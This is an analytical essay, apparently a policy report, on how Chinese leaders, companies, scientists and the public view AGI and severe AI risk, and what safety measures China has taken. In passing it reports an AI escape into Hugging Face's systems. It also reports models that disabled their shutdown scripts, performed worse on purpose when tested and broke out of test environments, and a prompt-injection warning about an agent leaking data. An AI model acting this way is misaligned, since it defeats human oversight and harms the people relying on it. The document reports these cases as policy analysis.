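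Yang, an expert writing in a Party journal, is ambitious for AI but rejects much of the American story about it. He describes AI in Marxist terms as a new "production tool", which extends human labour and has no consciousness or moral responsibility. He warns that treating it as a quasi-person could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also wants China to stop copying the West's habit of using ever more chips and electricity, and to use its factories to find a cheaper path. An official who shares these views would want the best AI in the world but would find the phrase "race to AGI" rather odd.

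In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng gives the use-first approach a geopolitical purpose. He compares China's release of open-source models to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, because the models draw in foreign developers and poorer countries while the United States keeps its best models closed. China could win that contest without being first to AGI. Di holds no official post that would make his view policy, but his argument shows that a use-first approach can be ambitious.

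Xi has even suggested that local governments are too keen on AI. In July 2025 he asked a conference on urban policy whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. (A reader quoted the remark from another Jamestown article in a forum thread started by JumpCrisscross.) This makes the provincial AGI programmes somewhat weaker evidence of what the central leadership thinks. Provincial officials compete for investment and promotion, and many of them will describe an ordinary technology park in whatever terms are fashionable.

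### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about chips. China doesn't have enough of them to easily train frontier models and also supply its factories. Yang admits that it still depends on others for the most advanced training chips, and Thompson describes it as significantly behind the United States in compute. During a shortage, each chip that goes to a laboratory pursuing AGI is one that a bank or a carmaker can't use. An order from Beijing to put one use ahead of the other would therefore be better evidence of its priorities than any slogan, but Jamestown cites no such order.

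The two camps also differ on how much a company's goals reveal about the state's. Jamestown treats the Alibaba chief executive's talk of superintelligence as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but such talk also attracts investors and engineers.

Leaders' silence about AGI is weak evidence of their views, as is their use of the word "general". Xi did not mention AGI to the Politburo in 2018, yet within about two years two ministries were backing an institute devoted to it, so his omission did not mean that the whole state was indifferent. Leaders may leave the term out because they prefer older official vocabulary such as "new-generation AI", do not want to commit themselves to a goal they could miss, or see no advantage in alarming Washington while it controls their supply of chips.

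The public record best fits a position between the two camps. The Chinese state wants to be at the frontier, funds some research aimed at AGI, and directs most of its official planning at economic use. It has not shown that it is organising the country to reach AGI first. In terms of the earlier example, it seems to value winning, but perhaps far less than it would if it believed that winning brought permanent dominance.

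### Xi's speech of July 2026

Until 2026, this debate was mostly about how much Beijing wanted AGI. Official statements that year also gave analysts more evidence about how much Beijing feared it.

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech that the Party press has been quoting ever since. He said AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared it to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, saying it should run both fast and steadily. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". That last phrase was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China put forward in 2023, but it carried more weight coming from Xi himself, at a conference that had attracted foreign leaders and the UN Secretary-General's endorsement.

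Commentators disagreed at first about which danger Xi had in mind. Two days after the speech, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the AI horse run both fast and steadily"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, summed up Xi's balance by saying that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of personal data, and it did not discuss AI escaping human control.

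On 24 July, after news of the OpenAI escape into Hugging Face's systems, the same website carried a long essay on loss of control by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told only to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. The essay cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, gave the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objections, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

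Zhong also blamed the escape on American policy, which he argued leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲, 2026) drew a different lesson from the same event in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the AI horse"), published in People's Daily on 6 August. Meng argued that openness makes everyone safer, because Hugging Face's engineers had needed a Chinese open model for their investigation when closed models refused to analyse the attack. Both writers treated loss of control as a serious danger and used it to support an existing Chinese position, so an American negotiator could reasonably believe their concern but discount their conclusions.

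### The *Qiushi* article and the threat to human survival

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the print edition of *Qiushi* went further. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks "that threaten human survival".

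The dispute over translation is about 智能爆发. Most English accounts render it as "intelligence explosion", the term for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Their reading is plausible, because the usual Chinese for the technical term is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 means an explosion like that of a bomb. 爆发 is used for volcanic eruptions and epidemics, and it can describe any sudden surge, such as the wave of new AI products since 2022.

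The rest of the article supports the technical meaning, or something close to it. Qing describes AI as a technology that can iterate on itself and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, with limits that existing tests cannot predict. A writer who meant only a boom in chatbots would have little reason to describe AI this way. The words about goals and human survival are clear under either reading, so the choice of translation matters less.

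Qing Yuan's identity is much harder to establish. *Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, although it gave Yu Xiaohui's in May. Party publications often use pen names for groups of writers, and this could be one. The byline does not show whether a senior official, a ministry or the journal's own staff wrote the piece.

People who think the article is important can point first to its publication in *Qiushi*, the Party's own journal. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The editors must have known that foreign governments would read it, especially in the week of a summit. The article also builds on Xi's July speech and repeats his demand for human control word for word. On this reading, the Party has told its officials that the most extreme risk is a respectable concern. A Chinese diplomat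 who raises it in talks with Washington can now cite the Party's journal rather than a foreign scientist.

There are at least equally good reasons not to treat the warning as policy. It is one sentence in a long article, listed after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing doesn't propose slowing AI development, and wants regulators to leave industry room to experiment. Qing also recommends that rivals start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would be a strange place to begin if the leadership had concluded that AI might kill everyone. The survival risk is the last example in an argument that no country can manage AI alone. Qing uses that argument to support the UN and a new Chinese-backed organisation, and to criticise countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

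So far, the lack of repetition counts against the stronger reading. On 1 December People's Daily published an essay on controllable AI, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system for AI development"), by Zhang Hongshi (张洪石, 2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi. The essay quotes Xi on human control and lists systems that get out of control as a source of public-safety and ethical problems, but it does not mention an intelligence explosion or a threat to survival. Two weeks is a short time, and a provincial academic might be the last to adopt a bold new phrase. Still, Xi's words about human control spread through the Party press within days of his speech, and the *Qiushi* sentence has not spread in that way.

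People's Daily, another Party publication, had printed such a fear before *Qiushi* did. In its January conversation, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible disaster, according to a reprint of Peng and Zeng. His words carried less authority than *Qiushi*'s because readers could take them as one scientist's opinion. In November *Qiushi* included the fear in its own account of the problem but, unlike Zeng, did not recommend slowing down.

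### Which 2025 judgements have aged badly

The five-year plan mentions AGI only briefly and without commitment, but it makes it difficult to maintain that AGI hardly figures in the highest-ranking Chinese plans, as a careful analyst could still have said in 2025. Thompson finds that experts are also less certain of the broader claim that China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning that neither its government nor its laboratories are seriously trying to build AGI. This is mainly because of what Chinese companies now say about their aims. The claim has weakened more for companies than for the state, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's point that there is no visible Chinese Manhattan Project still holds.

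Chinese leaders appear to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously rather than dismiss it as a Western fantasy. Xi has demanded that AI stay under human control, and Party outlets have explained paperclip maximisers to their readers. But a government can be sincerely worried about this risk and still think the answer is better engineering, Chinese leadership of global institutions and fewer American export controls. None of the 2026 texts commits Beijing to stop developing AI at any level of capability.

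Jamestown's 2025 analysis also now looks only partly right. The five-year plan supports its claim that AGI was becoming a higher policy priority. But its view that the Party sees AGI mainly as a prize seems incomplete, because the same leadership has spent much of 2026 talking about the danger. It would be a much stronger sign of a change in policy if Xi repeated the warning about human survival, or if it appeared in the readout of a Politburo meeting.

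## What Chinese companies, scientists and the public think

China's AI companies and scientists affect what an agreement could achieve, although they do not set the Party's policy. Companies would have to let inspectors into their data centres, and officials rely on scientists to explain the technology. The general public has much less influence. Each group's views need to be assessed separately, because a founder's promise of AGI to investors is poor evidence of what a professor or an office worker expects.

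### Companies

Chinese companies used to say little about AGI. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, predicted that it would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was forecasting 2026, according to *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics, and who seldom discuss AGI as a turning point in human history. It names two exceptions, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Other executives now talk about AGI too. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI, and the chief executive of Z.ai (also called Zhipu) says the company's original purpose was to explore AGI rather than to make money.

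Wu has been unusually direct. In September 2025 he called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence "the ultimate goal", the Jamestown Foundation reported. He also defined AGI, which removes the ambiguity of the Chinese term. His motives are less clear. Afra's essay *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* presents Wu as a believer. The editor who introduced the essay also found him sincere, but thought the stock market was a bigger reason for his statements. Alibaba's shares had jumped on the growth of its cloud business and its AI spending plans.

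Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, set out a more concrete programme in July 2026, when he told employees in an internal letter about a "Touch High" plan for AGI research. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported the plan in English. According to *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move 'three mountains'"), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, Z.ai will concentrate for two years on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, complete self-training and safety governance.

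In a long task, a model works for hours or weeks, breaking the task into steps and correcting its own mistakes. Tang's example is searching for a software vulnerability. An AI may be less talented than the best hackers, but thousands of copies of it can run day and night. A team of agents would divide such work as a company does, with some agents allocating compute and checking the others. 字母榜 explains that safety governance is on the list because AI that surpasses human intelligence will need limits.

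Tang also had good reason to make the letter's goals sound grand to investors. Two days earlier, Z.ai had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares and said it would spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027, and the letter told shareholders where their money would go. But a company that wanted only to impress the market would not need to raise the dangers of AI, and Tang has kept doing so. In November he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces it, a critical path to AGI that would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

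Tang accepts much of the danger, but his remedy differs from the one many Americans would choose. He argues that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), so a treaty that kept the strongest models private would go against his idea of safety.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI and also wants to build AGI, but he is in less of a hurry. He has dismissed worries that Tencent lags behind and called the race a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao said China's main bottlenecks were chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and the software that runs on the chips. jacquesthibs reported that Yao called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which could mean that it is obvious or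 that it is nothing to be alarmed about. If Yao thinks chip production limits the pace of progress, he has less reason to expect a sudden leap in software.

Liang seldom speaks in public, but in September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, published a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model efficiently, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The same reasoning leads two governments to race when each would rather hold back. Liu also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap. He was speaking for himself, so the post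 is not evidence of Liang's plans.

Strong products are weaker evidence of belief than any of these statements, because a company could build an excellent model simply to sell it. The Wire China argued in 2026 that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 shocked people who had wrongly taken Beijing's interest in deploying AI to mean that Chinese laboratories did not care about the frontier. The models do show that the laboratories care about the frontier.

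### Do companies take superintelligence seriously?

In November 2026 jacquesthibs described Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI but think less about artificial superintelligence (ASI). This was an impression, and jacquesthibs added that opinion can shift quickly.

As a claim about ambition, it does not fit Wu, who has named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal, and it is hard to reconcile with Tang's plan. Chinese media and researchers also discuss the subject openly. In August, Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* reported that leading institutions were turning from AGI towards superintelligence, though many obstacles remained. A month later, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Chow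 (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, had already described Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic in this area.

The judgement is better supported as a claim about speed and danger. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but without the sudden leap in software that Americans tend to imagine. A company that shares this view can aim for superintelligence without expecting it to arrive suddenly or escape human control.

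Such a company would estimate a low risk of catastrophe (q in the earlier example) because it expects to stay in control, and would see a ban on superintelligence as costly and unnecessary. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reached the similar practical conclusion that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to win support there, while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

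### Scientists

Chinese scientists have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for longer than most company leaders have. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of the most vocal, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. All three take the risks seriously, but they might not support the same treaty.

Huang, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted it might be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI, which they attributed to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that nobody can control. He has consistently expected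 AGI in about 2045.

Huang also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. But by mid-2025 he was arguing that people should strengthen their defences rather than weaken AI. He has called for investing as much in handling AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted this would happen, and his own academy has produced little safety research. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he would back a halt now.

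Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This is a demanding principle, because a developer whose safety work fell behind would have to hold back capabilities until it caught up. It would be hard to write into a treaty because there are no agreed units for measuring safety or capability.

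Zhou's laboratory has also sorted safety techniques into three layers. Techniques in the lowest layer train a model to behave roughly as people want, those in the next let people intervene in how it works, and those in the highest have the model reflect on its own values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that some of these, including mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings), are research goals rather than working methods.

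Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found Chinese AI research in the 1970s, is more worried than the others about present systems. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He also thinks control conflicts with intelligence, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

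Zhang warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The phrase probably refers to an AI's long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and ability to plan, though an English reader could take it to mean feelings. Those traits would be enough to make a system dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Other Chinese writers insist that AI has no consciousness, as Yang Jianlei did in his essay for a Party journal. Even if Yang is right that AI has no feelings, that doesn't answer Zhang's warning.

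Zeng Yi, who argued for a slower pace in People's Daily, went further than any of these three when he told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction.

Many other people in China find such warnings remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). In the article's hypothetical scenario, Beijing responds to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. The state's control over its networks gives it some reason for confidence, but the plan works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system is running within reach of the Chinese police. It would not stop copies of an open-weight model running on servers abroad.

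*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to doubt that Chinese scientists talk about safety to lull foreigners, as outsiders sometimes suspect. Many of their statements come from speeches in Chinese to purely Chinese audiences, with no publicity in English. Some scientists may still want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, especially those whose interest in safety is recent and has produced little research.

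### Surveys of students and researchers

Prominent scientists may not be typical, and surveys offer a broader view. Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. They recruited through "Treehole" forums, which only current students can use, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. To prevent duplicate answers, they collected participants' account identifiers from the messaging app WeChat and checked IP addresses. They copied many of the questions from American polls to allow comparison.

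| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
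| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |

The 60.7% figure is the most useful for anyone planning an agreement. Corvino and Li read it as a belief that safe AI requires cooperation, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed with the statement. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks of cooperation, such as foreign inspectors or a slower Chinese industry.

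The students' apparent concern about AI also depended on the wording of the question. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they chose the most worrying risk from AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions offered different alternatives.

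Americans differ less from the Chinese students than one might conclude from the 80% figure. Americans polled by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also ranked AI last among causes of extinction. In the same poll, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives, compared with 49% of the Chinese students. However, Americans were more willing to support a pause, with between 51% and 61% in favour, depending on the poll and the wording.

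These students may one day run ministries and companies, but they don't represent China as a whole, and Corvino and Li warn against generalising from them. Those who chose to answer a survey about AI may also have differed from those who ignored it. Answers to the two statements that touched on politics, about regulation and cooperation, matched the government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students who had just provided a WeChat identifier might not have felt anonymous. The answers also predate DeepSeek's R1 model and recent advances in AI agents.

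Corvino and Li cite a 2023 poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng runs, of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields. It asked about "strong AI", a term that covered AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76% thought strong AI was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. Because the poll used one term for all three, it can't show whether researchers separate AGI from superintelligence, as company leaders supposedly do. It is also too old to show what researchers believe in 2026.

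In the same centre's poll on pausing AI, support varied widely by proposal. Nearly 91% of participants wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and fewer than 6% wanted to pause all research on large models.

### The wider public

Larger surveys find great enthusiasm for AI in China. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A 2025 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG found that 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work, and 88% intentionally used it. The American figures were 52% and 48%.

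The essay argues that such questions cannot separate optimism from the fear of being left behind. In the late 1990s China's state companies laid off more than 24 million workers, while others grew rich in new industries. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality from this period, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they fear that missing it would mean missing everything. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent installed on their phones. People who expect AI to take their jobs might behave this way. According to figures cited in Asterisk, 95% are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs.

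None of these questions was about AGI, so high trust in a chatbot does not show support for building a superintelligence. The popularity of the term "AGI" doesn't show it either. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to specify which people and which meaning of AGI they have in mind.

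### Censorship and the "AI 2027" scenario

Chinese media are an uncertain guide to views that surveys miss, because censorship makes both what they print and what they leave out hard to interpret. Their treatment of "AI 2027", an American scenario published in April 2025, is an example. The scenario imagines AI surpassing human researchers in 2027. In it, a Chinese company called DeepCent races an American one, Chinese spies steal an American model, and in one ending AI wipes out humanity.

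Within a day, a Chinese article about the scenario appeared on WeChat, the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. It kept the warning that humans might have only months left in control, but its timeline omitted everything about China. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The clip stopped before the sections on the race with China and on AI that works against its makers.

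Several facts count against the obvious explanation, that Beijing did not want people to read about an AI race. The original website remained accessible in China without special software. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, users openly discussed the US-China race and chip controls in a thread with more than 155,000 views, and many complained that the scenario was biased against China. A post on another site, labelled science fiction, covered the theft of the model and even Taiwan, though only 24 people had viewed it two weeks later.

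The cuts could have come from a cautious writer, an editor, a website's rules or an official order. Copying may also have spread them. Several Chinese accounts described the 71-page report as having 76 pages, which suggests that they drew on one another, so the same omission in five articles may reflect a single decision. The light censorship elsewhere could mean that the authorities did not regard AGI as a security matter, or only that they saw no risk of unrest in posts that few people read. A later change, such as censors consistently blocking foreign forecasts about AGI, would be more informative.

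Censorship also affects people who try to speak frankly. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, broke off a sentence about how AI might lead to communism because he worried it would not get past the censors.

### From opinion to policy

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so a poll showing 60.7% support for cooperation gives them less incentive to propose a treaty than it might give a politician in a democracy. They do worry about unrest, so mass job losses would probably get their attention sooner than a survey about extinction. Public enthusiasm for AI gives them little reason to slow down, but it would not stop them from accepting limits if they decided to.

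Scientists are better placed to influence the leadership. Experts can speak fairly freely and help shape its position before it settles on one, and Huang and Zhou lead state-supported laboratories. Once the leadership has taken a position, scientists have much less room to speak. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese scientist who calls for a slowdown now risks sounding like Amodei. If Zeng and others start to say less about slowing down, they may have become more careful rather than changed their minds.

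## What China does about severe AI risk at home

Speeches are easy to make, so the actions of Chinese officials and companies are a second test of what they believe about AI risk. A rule that delays a product, or a decision to make a model worse at something customers want, is better evidence of concern. Such measures may still have other motives, such as pleasing a regulator or keeping chatbots off forbidden political subjects. It therefore matters whether a measure addresses severe risks (here, loss of control and misuse that could kill many people or cripple vital systems) or mainly content and social stability.

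| Measure | Who can enforce it | Cost to developers | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of generative AI services (2023) | The Cyberspace Administration, before launch | Testing, filtering and delay | Content and social stability |
| Industry safety commitments (December 2024) | Nobody | Low | Both |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Has no regulatory powers | None | Severe risks, through research and diplomacy |
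| Cybersecurity Law amendment (January 2026) | Creates no new duty for developers | Almost none so far | AI development and oversight in general |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Nobody directly | Low unless regulators start to insist on it | Both |
| Supreme court opinion on AI liability (autumn 2026) | Courts, after harm occurs | Damages if the provider is at fault | Ordinary harm |
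| DeepSeek's risk policy (December 2026) | The company's own committee | A delayed or cancelled open release | Severe risks |

### Binding rules

China's most demanding AI rules cover chatbots and similar services. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service could influence public opinion. The official testing standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

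The CAC enforces these rules, but they hardly address severe risk. A company that builds a model only for its own use does not have to register it, even though a loss of control could begin inside a laboratory. It is also unclear whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as a public service, so the rules may not cover the releases that matter most to other countries.

Beijing has known about this gap for some time but has not closed it. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought new regulation might be imminent because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was rapidly catching up with the frontier. A month later, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The government insists on having both, and the 2023 measures call for "equal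 emphasis on development and security". Chinese companies were still publishing weights in early December.

The CAC has also been slow to write new binding rules since 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the government became more cautious after an early burst of regulation and now works largely through technical standards. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is consistent with this. It mentions AI for the first time and promises state support for research and computing infrastructure, along with better ethics rules and risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, treats the change as a policy signal that puts no new binding duties on developers.

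The firm action Beijing took in 2026 was against a social harm. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a ban on AI companions that act as romantic partners for children. The same briefing covers a report by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. It deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, though it also suggests limits on how much autonomy an agent should have.

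Officials can still react quickly when an agent worries them. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's lobster mascot, which got more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Both were warnings to users and left the product available.

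Courts may put some pressure on developers. In an autumn 2026 opinion, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to software such as chatbots, so harm alone does not make the provider liable. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer owes compared with its user. The standard is stricter for robots than for software. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to test its agents, but the threat of damages does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway.

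### The safety framework

Severe risks get far more attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version concentrated on flaws in AI systems and on how people use them. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the second, in 2025, paid more attention to wider effects on jobs and ethics and added principles for trustworthy AI (interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!", 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the second version was not binding but might preview future standards and possibly regulations.

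Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") announced the framework's third version on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is unusually specific about loss of control. It describes models that refused to stop after a user ordered a shutdown and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Other models deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control.

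The framework came out two months before the *Qiushi* article about threats to human survival. It calls for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" and for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The *Qiushi* warning looks less like one anonymous writer's idea because a technical committee guided by the main regulator had already put similar language into a national document.

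But the same paragraph makes AI innovation and development the "first priority". The framework sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop training. It acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can send a fix to every copy, but it also criticizes closed models for opaque safety rules that outsiders find hard to audit. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a single document can cover both rogue AI and a shortage of chips.

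Wen called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, although it isn't mandatory. A Chinese company might well follow a non-binding text if the body behind it also decides which chatbots may launch. The framework could therefore matter more than its legal status suggests, but to confirm this we would need a case in which the CAC held a company to the parts about severe risk.

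Some state advisers weigh those parts differently. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank's own tests found that most coding models had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, which is a more immediate problem.

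### Pledges and the safety association

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They made several promises, including to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about their safety work. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in China and the US. However, the commitments carried no penalty for companies that failed to act on them. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy invites companies to register, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

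The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to another Carnegie Endowment study (2025). It is called a research network in Chinese, and it brings together existing institutions. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. CnAISDA gives foreign scientists someone to talk to, but it cannot require anyone to submit a model for testing. Its existence is therefore better evidence of interest in cooperation than of control over Chinese laboratories.

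### What companies have given up

Moonshot made a bigger sacrifice in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available AI can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so Moonshot gave up first place among these open models on a skill that legitimate security firms also want.

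Moonshot did make a sacrifice, but the released model, K3.1 Pro, is still very good at hacking. It succeeds nearly two and a half times as often as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. Removing material from that later training would not erase what K3 had already learned, and a model that gets better at programming will probably also get better at finding flaws in programs.

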